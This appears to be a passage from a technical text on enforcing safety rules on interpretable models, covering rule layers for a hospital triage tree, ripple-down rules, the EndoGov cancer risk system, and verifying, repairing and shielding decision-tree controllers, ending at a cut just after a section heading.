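The hospital can also leave the tree exactly as it was and apply the rules first. This arrangement is a rule layer. A program goes through the rules in order of precedence, and the first rule whose premise the patient meets decides. The tree decides only for patients who meet no premise:

```
1. hospice order on file?                            → ward
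2. saturation below 90 and breathing rate above 30?  → intensive care
3. anyone else                                       → use the triage tree
```

If $c_j$ is the decision that rule $j$ requires and $T$ is the tree, the combined model is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}c_j & \text{for the first } j \text{ with } P_j(x)\\ T(x) & \text{if no premise holds.}\end{cases}$$

Obedience follows from the order of the steps. A patient who meets the premise of Rule 1 and has no hospice order never reaches the tree, so no leaf can send that patient home. This would still be true if the hospital replaced the tree with a neural network. (A shield does a similar job for machines, by blocking actions that would be unsafe in their current state.)

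The layer and the old tree together give the same decision as the edited 31-node tree for every possible patient, so their accuracy is also the same. The hospital can choose between them based on how easy they are to read and maintain.

Rules are easier to change in a separate layer. If the physicians raise the saturation threshold from 90 to 92, they change one number. In the edited tree they would have to change it in three places, and a tree trained under the rules would need a new search. The program can also record which line produced each decision, which helps explain to a doctor why a patient went to intensive care.

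The order of the lines can also save time when values are missing. Rule 1 needs both measurements, but line 1 already sends a patient with a hospice order to the ward, so nobody has to take the measurements before the decision.

### What the layer leaves in place

The tree itself is still unsafe. Without the layer, it would send home a patient with an oxygen saturation of 86% and 34 breaths a minute, which could happen if somebody copies only the tree into another hospital's software. Reusing a model's score can cause the same problem. A rule that admits every asthmatic with pneumonia would correct the admission decision, but a model that had learned that asthma is protective would still put asthmatics near the bottom of a list ranked by risk.

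The layer also doesn't help patients who nearly meet a rule. A patient with a saturation of exactly 90 and 34 breaths a minute falls just outside Rule 1, and the tree uses neither number. Editing the tree has the same weakness. But a tree trained under the rules will usually contain an oxygen test, and might use it for such patients if the records support that.

A reader has to combine the rules with the model. Behind the layer, the "home" leaf applies only to patients in its region who have no hospice order and do not meet both conditions of Rule 1. Working this out is manageable with two rules but harder with 20.

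The same goes for the rules. Line 2 applies only if the patient has no hospice order, but it doesn't state that condition, so a physician who adds a rule also has to decide where to put it.

### Which records to train the tree on

If the hospital trains a new tree to go behind the layer, it can use all 10,000 records or only those that meet no rule's premise. Writing $c(x_i)$ for the layer's decision, the combined model's errors on the records are

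$$\sum_{i:\ \text{a rule applies}}\mathbb{1}[c(x_i)\neq y_i]\;+\sum_{i:\ \text{no rule applies}}\mathbb{1}[T(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

The tree affects only the second sum, which is over the records that the rules don't cover. To minimise the total, the learner should therefore train only on those records.

Training the model on all the records, including those of patients the layer handles, can lead to worse decisions. Suppose 100 past patients were over 60 with a heart rate above 110, and 60 of them had hospice orders and went to the ward. Of the other 40, 30 went to intensive care and 10 to the ward. A leaf trained on all 100 gives "ward", because 70 of them went there. But behind the layer, this leaf receives only patients without a hospice order, and three quarters of those went to intensive care. A tree trained on all the records could avoid the mistake by testing for a hospice order, but it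 would need an extra test for something the layer has already checked.

The argument for training on all the records is that rules change. If the physicians withdraw Rule 2, a tree trained on the leftovers would have to make decisions about hospice patients without having learned from any. The hospital would have to retrain it, losing part of the advantage of a separate layer. The choice hardly matters for a rule as narrow as Rule 1, which covers 20 records, but for broad rules it seems better to train on the leftovers and accept some retraining.

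Either way, the hospital should measure the tree's accuracy on the patients the tree will decide for. The whole model's accuracy can look good just because the rules handle the easy cases.

### Ripple-down rules

A rule layer can also grow one correction at a time, as in ripple-down rules, a method from Sydney. The Garvan Institute there had used a program called Garvan ES-1 to interpret thyroid tests since 1984. The program had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses, and a small change to one rule could affect many others. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that a rebuild with the new method took about 550 simpler rules. Experts could add about ten rules an hour, up from two a day with the old program.

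The idea behind it concerns how experts talk. As Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains, its inventors argued that experts never really describe how they reach a conclusion. They justify it, and the justification fits the case in front of them. The method therefore asks for a reason only when the program has got a case wrong, and uses that reason only in the same context:

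1. The program tests a rule. If the premise holds, it goes on to the exceptions stored under that rule. If not, it goes to the next alternative.
2. It gives the conclusion of the last rule whose premise held.
3. If the expert rejects the conclusion, the program shows the new case next to the old case for which somebody wrote the failed rule.
4. The expert picks one or more differences between the two cases. These become the premise of a new rule, which the program stores as an exception to the failed one.

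In one of the thyroid examples, the new patient differed from the old one in three ways. The expert chose one difference, that the new patient was sick, as the only condition for the exception. The exception can affect only patients who would otherwise have received the failed rule's conclusion, so the expert does not have to think about the other rules.

Suppose the hospital had started with Rule 1 alone and added Rule 2 in this way. A breathless patient with a hospice order goes to intensive care. A physician objects and adds an exception to Rule 1 that sends patients with hospice orders to the ward. The next day, a different rule sends a 72-year-old with a racing heart, normal oxygen and a hospice order to intensive care. The exception applies only to Rule 1, so the physician has to write it again for this rule. Putting Rule 2 at the top of a layer would cover both patients.

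A more serious problem for safety rules is that checking stored cases protects only past decisions. Suppose a patient with chronic lung disease arrives with a saturation of 89 and 32 breaths a minute, and a physician adds "chronic lung disease: ward" as an exception to Rule 1. The old case behind Rule 1 had no lung disease, so its decision stays the same and the program accepts the exception. If the next patient with chronic lung disease has a saturation of 70, that patient also goes to the ward. A hospital that wants ripple-down rules should keep its hard rules in a layer above them, where nobody can add an exception without a full review.

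### What happened in long use

An early paper, *Ripple down rules*, describes building such a system as a minor daily task of correcting wrong interpretations. Its example was PEIRS, a program that wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, PEIRS ran for about four years, growing from about 200 rules to about 2,000, all built by a trainee pathologist. It commented on about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports. The hospital stopped using it because a new information system could not exchange cases with it.

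Customers of Pacific Knowledge Systems, the company that followed, have more than 800 rule bases. The largest has about 16,000 rules. Another reached 3,000 rules over eight years, and its experts spent about 28 hours on it in the first year and roughly ten hours or less in each later year. The median time to add a rule is a minute or two. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, a 2011 analysis of the company's logs, found that experts kept adding rules for years, and that how quickly they added them did not depend on the size or age of the rule base.

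These are unusually long records of real use, and good evidence that experts can maintain a very large set of rules. They measure time and growth, though, and do not show how often the rules were right. (Paul Compton, one of the inventors, has a small shareholding in the company.)

The rule bases grow partly because, in the purer versions of the method, people never delete or change a rule that is too broad, but add exceptions to it. Richards also describes how corrections repeat. The original version gives one conclusion per case, so adding a second kind of conclusion to a five-rule example meant overriding all five rules. A later version allows several conclusions, but it can reach the same wrong conclusion by two routes, and each needs its own exception. Commercial programs now copy the exception automatically. In tests, experts usually needed only two or three corrections to make a rule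 precise enough.

Gaines and Compton measured how much smaller a rule base could be if a program learned it from data instead of an expert writing it by hand. Their program, Induct, learns ripple-down rules. It writes a rule for the most common diagnosis, then runs again on the exceptions to that rule and on the cases the rule doesn't cover. On 9,514 thyroid cases, it produced 174 rules with 478 conditions, compared with 550 hand-written rules with 731 conditions for the same data. The expert had added each rule in response to a single error, while Induct could use every relevant case. In a separate comparison on 1,514 held-out cases, error rates were close, at 2.3% for Induct and 2.8% for the hand-written rules.

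The same researchers split ten years of thyroid data into eight batches and learned rules from each. Each batch's rules were wrong on between 3.8% and 8.2% of the next batch, and the first batch's rules were wrong on 12.3% of the last. A change in hospital procedures was part of the cause, which suggests that any rule layer will need regular maintenance even if its rules were right at the start.

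### Hard rules before softer judgement in cancer care

*EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more elaborate rule layer for cancer of the lining of the womb. The system assigns each patient to one of four risk groups. Guidelines give some genetic findings priority over the tumour's appearance, so a tumour with a mutation in the POLE gene counts as low risk even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. Like Rule 1, this rule is hard to learn from data because such tumours are uncommon.

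Three components summarise the tissue images, the genetic data and the clinical record. A program then compares the summaries with rules taken from the guidelines, each with a priority number. If any hard rule applies, the one with the highest priority determines the result. Otherwise, the program uses softer rules from a guideline table. If confidence is low, it also uses a language model to weigh the evidence, but the model cannot override a hard rule.

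The researchers tested the system on 541 patients. The violation rates below are for the 224 patients for whom the program detected a hard rule's condition.

| System | Accuracy | Hard rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network without rules | 0.904 | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.460 | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied afterwards | 0.529 | 0% |
| Guideline rules only | 0.800 | 0.93% |
| Hard rules, then logistic regression | 0.884 | 0% |
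| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Llama-3.3-70B | 0.882 | 0.93% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 0.791 | 0.93% |

The most useful row for the triage hospital is the one with logistic regression. It is close to the simple layer at the start of this section, with a readable model behind the rules. It broke no hard rule and was about as accurate as the full system with Llama. The best version of EndoGov was clearly more accurate, but a person cannot read a language model from top to bottom. (GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score alone is a poor guide to what current models would do.)

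The layer mostly worked, but EndoGov's two violations came from an error in the rule code. One rule puts tumours with an abnormal p53 gene in the high-risk group, with an exception for very early ones, and the program applied the exception to two patients who did not qualify. The layer can therefore guarantee compliance only if the rules are coded correctly.

The published rules also show that order can change the result. One hard rule gives "high-intermediate" to tumours with faulty DNA repair from stage II onwards, and another gives "high" to any tumour from stage III onwards. By the priority numbers, a stage III tumour with faulty repair should get "high-intermediate". Yet in the paper's count of which rule decided each of the 279 cases on the hard path, the faulty-repair rule decided none. The paper's table lists seven hard rules but its text mentions five, so it is unclear which version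 ran.

A larger problem is that a rule can apply only if the program detects its condition. In an audit of 212 patients with a decisive POLE or p53 finding, the system missed the finding in 11, five of whom did not get the right risk group. Most of the problems occurred in patients without direct DNA results, for whom the program had to infer the tumour type from RNA. Accuracy was 0.986 with DNA results and 0.852 without them.

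On 95 patients from another collection, EndoGov's accuracy was 0.842, compared with 0.684 for the logistic regression and at most 0.305 for the neural networks. The reference answers came from the same guidelines as the rules, which favours EndoGov, and the researchers had not adapted the networks to the new data. EndoGov misidentified the tumour type in all 15 patients it classified wrongly, and 14 of them were high-risk patients it placed in a lower group.

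The triage hospital has the same weakness. If a loose finger sensor shows 95 for a patient whose saturation is 86, Rule 1 will not apply, whether it is in a layer or in the tree. Dai and colleagues suggest sending cases with indirect evidence to a person. In their simulation, the system then handled the cases of about two thirds of the 541 patients by itself, with an accuracy of 0.986.

### Choosing between a layer and an integrated tree

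A separate layer suits rules that change often. Dai and colleagues estimate that updating their layer for a new guideline would take three to five person-days, without retraining the neural networks. A separate layer also suits a hospital that has bought its model and cannot edit it, or that needs several models to follow the same rules. Physicians can review and approve a short list of rules without reading the model.

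Rules may also work better than learned patterns on data unlike the training data. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a project at IBM to clean up Indian street addresses. The rules and the learned models did about equally well on addresses from the area the training data came from, but the rules did much better on addresses from the whole country.

An integrated tree is better when people have to follow the whole decision themselves, for instance from a chart on the wall when the computers are down. Each path includes all its conditions, so nobody needs to remember what an earlier list excluded. Nobody can switch off the rules by accident or copy the tree without them. A learning algorithm that is given the rules can also choose the other tests to fit them, so that one oxygen test may serve both a rule and the ordinary decision, whereas a tree behind a separate layer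 may test oxygen again.

For the two triage rules, a separate layer looks like the better place to start. The staff already know the tree, and the physicians may well adjust the thresholds after seeing how many patients each rule sends to intensive care. Once the rules stop changing, the hospital can train an integrated tree and compare it with the current tree plus the layer on the same patients.

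## Decision trees that control machines

The triage tree makes one decision per patient, so physicians can judge each decision by itself. A tree that controls a machine, such as a car or a heating system, makes a new decision every few seconds or minutes. The state is the set of numbers that describe the machine and its surroundings at one moment. The tree takes the state as input and outputs an action, such as braking, which affects the next state. A policy is any rule that gives an action for every state, such as a tree or a neural network. Most of the policies below come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward over time.

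### How a car can obey a rule and still crash

Take an invented car that is driving towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s², and it makes one decision per second with this tree:

```
distance at most 40 m?
├─ yes: brake
└─ no:  keep speed
```

The engineers require that no action may cause a crash before the next decision. Starting 55 m from the obstacle, the car does this:

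| Time | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | keep speed |
| 1 s | 35 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | brake |
| 2 s | 17.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | brake |
| 3 s | 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | brake |

The first three decisions obey the rule. At the fourth, every possible action breaks it, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The mistake came three seconds before the fourth decision, when the car was 55 m from the obstacle and kept its speed. If it had braked then, it would have stopped with 15 m to spare.

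At speed $v$ and braking rate $b$, a car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. Once it has less than that, a crash is certain, although nothing has gone wrong yet. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, call the states from which failure is unavoidable the losing set. With a finite number of states, a program can compute it backwards from the set $U$ of states where the failure has already happened:

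$$L_0=U,\qquad L_{k+1}=L_k\cup\{s:\ \text{every action leads from } s \text{ into } L_k\}.$$

When a round adds no new states, the set is complete and is called the losing set $L$. The engineers can then replace their rule with a better one: from any state outside $L$, choose an action that stays outside $L$. Such an action always exists, because a state without one would already be in $L$. A policy that starts outside $L$ and obeys this rule at every decision never fails.

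A rule on single decisions can guarantee safety over time only if someone has worked out where each action leads and where later actions can lead from there. Kresse and colleagues note that computing the losing set exactly can take too long, and that for some general classes of system no algorithm can compute it.

Rules that depend only on the current state can still improve a policy. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extracted rules from trained policies in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) and used expert knowledge of symmetries to extend them. For example, if a Pac-Man policy had learned to avoid walls to the north, they could add the same rule for the east. Enforcing the most useful of the extended rules raised the reward, but the team did not try to prove that the policies were safe.

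### Copying a neural controller into a tree

In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural networks because trees are much easier to check. Their method lets the current tree control the system, records the action the network would have taken in each state, and trains a new tree on all the actions recorded so far. It gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. On the video game Pong, it produced a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes, while an older method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

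They also extracted a 31-node tree for a simpler version of Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from falling past a paddle. The tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem region, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The proof shows that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there, so the argument holds however long the game lasts. They proved safety for only ten steps of a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and used a simplified version of the physics.

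### A tree that heats and cools a building

A later study, *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024), checked much larger trees. The task was to choose a target temperature for a room every 15 minutes, based on the room temperature, the weather and the number of people present. Existing controllers for this task used a learned model of the building to try out random plans, and they could be erratic. In identical weather, one had a more than 10% chance of choosing 15 °C and also a more than 10% chance of choosing 22 °C. An and colleagues ran such a controller repeatedly on each of many situations, kept its most frequent choice for each, and trained a tree on those choices.

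They set three criteria for the tree, with a winter comfort range of 20 to 23.5 °C:

1. If the room is comfortable, it should stay comfortable with at least a required probability.
2. If the room is too warm, the target must be below the room temperature.
3. If the room is too cold, the target must be above the room temperature.

The second and third criteria concern single decisions, so the researchers could prove that the tree met them by checking leaf regions. When a leaf failed, they changed its target to the middle of the comfort range. This always works because the middle is warmer than any room that is too cold and cooler than any that is too warm. The change may heat or cool the room more than necessary, but it adds no nodes.

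| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the tree | 1,199 | 3,291 |
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves changed for criterion 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves changed for criterion 3 | 0 | 88 |
| Estimate for criterion 1 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

As printed, the algorithm checks only leaves whose whole region lies outside the comfort range. It would skip a leaf covering 19 to 21 °C, even though a room at 19 °C is too cold. The guarantee requires the broader check described in the accompanying text.

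The researchers only estimated the first criterion, which is about safety over time. They sampled typical situations and used the learned model to predict the room temperature one step later. They argue that looking one step ahead is as good as looking many steps ahead, because any path out of the comfort range must include a last comfortable state, which the sampling can find. This method is good at finding bad states, but it does not give the chance of staying comfortable all day. If each step had an independent 5.4% chance of failure, the Pittsburgh room would stay comfortable for five hours only about a third of the time. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher.

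In simulations of one January, the trees saved 149.6 kWh in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson compared with the building's standard controller. The best earlier method saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues report that savings rose by 68.4% on average, which mostly reflects the large relative gain in Tucson. Total savings across the two cities rose by about 37%. They also report a 14.8% improvement in comfort. They did not compare the Tucson tree before and after the 88 edits, so the edits' effect on energy and comfort is unknown.

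The trees were probably larger than necessary. Performance levelled off at about 100 training examples, but the trees kept growing well beyond that point.

### Retraining a tree where it fails

Two papers from November 2026 start from a controller that has failed a safety check and try to fix it. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, work with decision trees of depth 7. Their program checks a tree over many steps:

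1. It starts with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. It cuts the box along the tree's leaf regions, so that each piece has a single action.
3. It works out where each piece moves under its action, and encloses the result in a new box.
4. If a box reaches an unsafe state, the check fails. Otherwise the program repeats the process for the next step.

The new boxes can be slightly too large, so the check may raise a false alarm. But they include every state the system can reach, so a tree that passes is safe for the number of steps checked, provided the equations of motion are right.

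When a tree fails, the program traces the bad box back through the actions that led to it and retrains the tree with half of the practice runs starting from those earlier states, because no action can prevent the failure by the time it occurs. König and colleagues compared this with the same procedure using only ordinary starting states, on two standard problems. In one, the tree must keep a pole upright on a cart for 200 steps. In the other, it must get a car with a weak engine out of a valley within 200 steps by rocking it back and forth, so the requirement is to reach a goal rather than to avoid a danger.

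| | Before | Retrained on failures | Ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Pole: average reward (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Car: runs proved to reach the goal | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Car: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The method worked well for the car. For the pole, it never produced a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the checking program ran out of memory. The reward also fell, though the median was still 492, so most of the drop came from a minority of badly damaged policies. The researchers suspect that retraining caused the drop, because its practice runs stopped at step 200 while the reward covers up to 500 steps.

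Retraining changes the tree's tests and leaves but keeps its depth at 7, so the tree can have at most 255 nodes. The paper does not give node counts after retraining. Staff would have to reread the whole tree, as with the retrained trees of Huang and colleagues.

The same paper gives a good reason not to rely on average reward. The researchers picked six tree policies, some made up of several trees, that scored at least 490 out of 500 on the pole task. None passed the check for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27. One of the six failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an ordinary test of a thousand runs would almost certainly miss the failures.

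### Changing only the decisions that lead to a crash

Kresse and colleagues leave most of the controller unchanged. Their controllers are small digital circuits rather than trees, but each one divides the possible states into boxes, called cells, and takes one action in each cell, so a cell works much like a leaf region in a tree.

Their program, ReachECO, also tracks boxes forward until one is about to enter an unsafe state. It then looks for a different action that would keep that box safe. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, and it keeps going back until it finds one. For the car at the start of this section, it would go back from the last second to the decision at 55 m. Fixing different failures can require different actions in the same cell, just as two safety rules can conflict. A solver therefore looks for one action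 per cell that meets every requirement and stays close to the original policy. The program then checks the changed controller again.

If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe from every starting state in the chosen region, either for a set number of steps or forever. ReachECO can prove that the controller is safe forever when another step adds no new reachable states. The researchers also prove that ReachECO always finishes, though it may answer "unknown". If it tries every action, it will find a repair whenever one exists that its approximate calculations can confirm.

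The repair was tested on a car following another car, a small vehicle steering around obstacles, and a spacecraft docking. Before the repair, the five car-following controllers crashed in about a quarter of sampled runs. Afterwards they never crashed, and a proof covers runs of any length. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carried a large penalty.

| Controller | Cells changed | Circuit size before | Size added |
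|---|---|---|---|
| Car following, losing set known | 91 | 1,273 | 129 |
| Car following, losing set unknown | 153 | 1,273 | 211 |
| Steering round obstacles | 39 | 1,969 | 76 |
| Docking, first controller | 5 | 6,860 | 50 |
| Docking, second controller | 0 | 6,894 | 0 |
| Docking, third controller | 3,309 | 6,878 | about 6,400 |

Sizes are counted in lookup tables, the basic parts of the circuit, and the car-following rows are averages over the five controllers. The third docking controller nearly doubled in size, although the repair changed less than 0.001% of its cells and left its reward about the same. A small change in behaviour can therefore require a much larger circuit when it is scattered over many small boxes. A tree would have the same problem, because isolating one cell could take up to eight tests, two for each of docking's four inputs.

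Retraining can also lead to a proof, but it changes the controller's behavior far more. When the researchers supplied the losing set and retrained the car-following controllers on their failures, the new controllers passed the check but acted differently from the originals in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO.

Some of the changes may be unnecessary. The steering controller had no failures in 1,000 sampled runs, but ReachECO had to change 39 cells before it could prove the controller safe, and the vehicle almost never entered several of them. Those cells may be unsafe in rare cases, or the boxes in the calculation may have been too large.

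### How to compute a shield

Repair changes the policy itself, whereas a shield leaves the policy unchanged and blocks its unsafe actions, much as a rule layer overrides the triage tree. But a program computes the shield from a model of the environment, while experts write the rule layer.

The model lists the possible states, the actions and the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The user also sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on acceptable risk. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the chance that something goes wrong within the next $h$ steps if the system takes that action and then the safest available action every time after that:

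$$r_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;r_{h-1}(s'),\qquad r_h(s)=\min_a r_h(s,a).$$

The risk is 1 in any state that already breaks the safety requirement, and $r_0$ is 0 in all others. The program starts from $r_0$ and computes the risk for longer horizons one step at a time.

Suppose a robot on an icy grid moves as intended with probability 0.95 and otherwise slips into a hole, and the shield blocks any move with a risk above 0.075. If the intended square has no risk, the move has a risk of 0.05 and the shield allows it. If the intended square itself has a risk of 0.05, the total is $0.95\times0.05+0.05=0.0975$, and the shield blocks the move.

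Every state then belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | Risk of the actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | all within the limit | every action |
| Critical | some within the limit, some above it | the actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | all above the limit, but no failure yet | only the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | the failure has already happened | nothing |

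With $\varepsilon=0$, the dangerous states are those where no action can remove the risk of failure. When $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the limit applies to each decision separately. A policy that took ten separate 7.5% risks of failure would fail more than half the time, even though the shield might have allowed every one of them.

### Explaining a shield with several small trees

A shield is usually a huge table of states and allowed actions, which nobody can read. A single decision tree can represent the same table, but it may also be large, because each leaf has to give a whole set of allowed actions. Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into levels. Take a car at position 3 with an obstacle at position 7, where the driver wants to know why the car may not keep its speed:

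- The first-level tree gives the class of the state. The distance is between 3 and 10 m, so the state is critical.
- A second-level tree covers only the states in that leaf and shows which actions are allowed. The distance is below 5 m, so the car may only brake.
- The third level shows what would follow from the blocked action. Keeping speed takes the car to position 5, and from there it crashes within two steps even if it brakes.

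The first two levels reproduce the shield exactly. The third is a branching diagram of possible futures rather than a decision tree. The program adds the most likely failures to it until their total probability exceeds the limit. On one icy grid, the futures for a blocked move north had a combined probability of 0.08, just over the limit of 0.075.

The researchers measured the sizes for simulated motorway driving, with two or three lanes and fixed or variable speed, and for steering an aircraft along a taxiway.

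| Task | Entries in the shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level trees, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

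(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the largest case: just under 70 nodes for the first level, and an average of 36 for the second.)

Most of the reduction in size comes from replacing a table with a tree. In the largest case, a table of 232,216 entries becomes one tree of 555 nodes, more than 400 times smaller. Splitting the tree then lets someone with a question about one situation consult a first-level tree of 57 nodes and a second-level tree of about 45, instead of one tree of 555.

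But someone who wants to check the whole shield may not have fewer nodes to read. A tree of 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if 12 of them were critical or dangerous, their second-level trees would have about 540 nodes in total. The average tree size can also hide a large tree. For two lanes with changeable speed, one second-level tree had 81 nodes while the others were small.

Tree size depends on the layout of the hazards as well as the number of states. On icy grids where holes took up about 4% of the squares, the trees stayed small even when the grids were very large. With 20% holes they grew, because a square near several holes is often dangerous instead of critical, and the tree has to distinguish the two.

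Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable a shield is by its number of nodes. They have not tested the trees on people, and list a user study as future work. The trees explain only what the shield forbids. The policy that chooses among the allowed actions is still a neural network, so a reader can learn that a car may brake or change lanes, but not which it will do.

### Tests supplied by an expert

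These trees are small partly because experts gave the program useful quantities to test. The invented car shows why that helps. Keeping speed for one more second is safe only if the distance left afterwards is more than the stopping distance:

$$d - v > \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

The boundary between "keep speed" and "brake" is a curve, but an ordinary test compares one input with one number, so the tree has to approximate the curve with a staircase. Suppose speeds are whole numbers from 1 to 30 m/s and distances are whole metres. Every speed then has a different threshold for the distance, and a tree that brakes only when it has to needs two leaves for each speed. That makes 60 leaves and 119 nodes. If an expert supplies the quantity $m=d-v-v^2/10$, the same policy needs only three nodes:

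```
m above 0?
├─ yes: keep speed
└─ no:  brake
```

A more cautious tree could also be small without the new quantity. Braking whenever the distance is at most 120 m would be safe at every speed up to 30 m/s, but a car at 5 m/s would then brake at 120 m even though it needs only 2.5 m to stop.

For the motorway, Rieder and colleagues supplied quantities such as the distance that would be left before the car had to act if it sped up or slowed down, and whether it was next to another vehicle. For the largest case they added whether the car could slow to the speed of the vehicle in front in time. Many nodes in the first-level tree still handled special cases, such as moving to the right-hand lane and then braking or moving back. They report that adding a quantity for these cases would shrink the tree drastically but require more detailed knowledge of driving.

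Supplied quantities have drawbacks that node counts do not measure. A reader has to understand $m$, which is harder than understanding a distance. The leaf regions are also no longer boxes in the original inputs, so checking them requires a solver that is given the formula for $m$. If the formula is wrong, for example because the road is wet and the car brakes at only 3 m/s², every leaf that depends on it is wrong too.

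### What each guarantee assumes about the environment

Rule 1 depends only on the tree's numerical inputs and its decision. A guarantee about what happens later also depends on how the world responds to that decision.

| Source | What holds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, simple Pong | the tree never loses | exact laws of motion, and a minimum vertical speed for the ball |
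| An and colleagues, criteria 2 and 3 | the target is on the correct side of the room temperature | nothing about the building, but the room may still not reach the target |
| An and colleagues, criterion 1 | only an estimate | a learned model of the building, and weather like that in past records |
| König and colleagues | no failure, or arrival at the goal, within the steps proved | known laws of motion without chance, and a start in the given region |
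| Kresse and colleagues, car following | no crash, ever | reliable bounds on the motion, a start in the given region, and a car in front that keeps a constant speed |
| Rieder and colleagues | every allowed action is within the risk limit, except in dangerous states | correct probabilities for every state and action |

The assumption about the car in front is strong, because drivers most need protection when that car brakes. The braking in that study is also unrealistic, at up to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

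On the three-lane motorway, Rieder and colleagues set the risk limit to zero, so the shield should have prevented every crash. A few crashes still occurred during training because the model did not match the simulator exactly. A real road would be much harder to model than a simulator whose rules the researchers could look up. All of these guarantees also assume that the measured state is the true one, so a faulty distance sensor could defeat any of them, just as a loose finger sensor could defeat Rule 1.

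The triage hospital would face this problem if it wanted to prove that no patient waits on the ward for more than an hour with falling oxygen. The proof would need a model of how quickly patients get worse and how quickly staff respond, with limits that hold even in unusual cases, and the hospital is unlikely to have one. It could instead require a new oxygen reading every 15 minutes and repeat triage for any patient whose reading has fallen. Staff can check both steps without predicting anything about the patient.

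## Counting how much the model grows and making it smaller

The same safety rule can add three nodes to a model or several thousand, depending on where it is added and how many other rules there are. To calculate the growth, let $k$ be the number of tests in the rule's premise, $S$ the size of the old tree, and $m$ the number of leaves that violate the rule.

### One rule in three places

If the hospital edits the leaves, each violating leaf becomes a chain of $k$ tests with $k+1$ leaves. This replaces one node with $2k+1$, so editing $m$ violating leaves adds at most $2km$ nodes and at most $k$ levels. It adds fewer nodes if the tests on some paths already determine part of the premise. Rule 1 has two tests and three violating leaves, so it grew the triage tree from 7 nodes to $7+2\cdot 2\cdot 3=19$.

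The chain can also go at the root, the top of the tree. A patient who passes all $k$ tests gets the rule's conclusion. But a patient can fail at any of the tests, and each failure leads to a separate branch, so the old tree has to appear $k$ times:

```
saturation below 90?
├─ yes: breathing rate above 30?
│       ├─ yes: intensive care
│       └─ no:  triage tree (7 nodes)
└─ no:  triage tree again (7 nodes)
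```

The new size is $kS+k+1$, or 17 nodes for Rule 1.

A rule layer needs no copies of the tree, because every patient who fails a test goes on to the same one. The layer adds $k$ tests and one conclusion, so Rule 1 brings the total to 10. Putting a rule at the top of a rule list increases the model's size by the same amount.

Rule 2 has a single test, for a hospice order. Applying the rule by editing leaves adds this test in six places. Placing the rule at the root or in the layer adds only the test and a "ward" leaf.

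| Placement | Size after one rule | With Rule 1 | With Rules 1 and 2 | Most tests for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited leaves | at most $S+2km$ | 19 | 31 | 5 |
| Root | $kS+k+1$ | 17 | 19 | 5 |
| Rule layer | $S+k+1$ | 10 | 12 | 5 |

The last column is the same for all three, so a hospital that looked only at depth would miss the difference.

The order of rules at the root also affects the tree's size. If Rule 1 were above Rule 2, both copies of the triage tree and Rule 1's conclusion would each need a separate hospice test, and the tree would have 23 nodes instead of 19. Rules with a single test therefore belong at the top if their rank allows it.

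For larger trees, the root is often the wrong place for a rule. A tree with $L$ leaves has $2L-1$ nodes, so putting a rule with $k$ tests at the root adds $2(k-1)L+2$ nodes, while editing the $m$ leaves that violate it adds at most $2km$. If a tree has 500 leaves and 20 of them violate a rule with three tests, editing those leaves adds at most 120 nodes, while putting the rule at the root adds 2,002. The hospital can also put the chain partway down, above a branch where most leaves violate the rule, and compare the two counts for that branch alone.

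### Why ten short rules can need a thousand leaves

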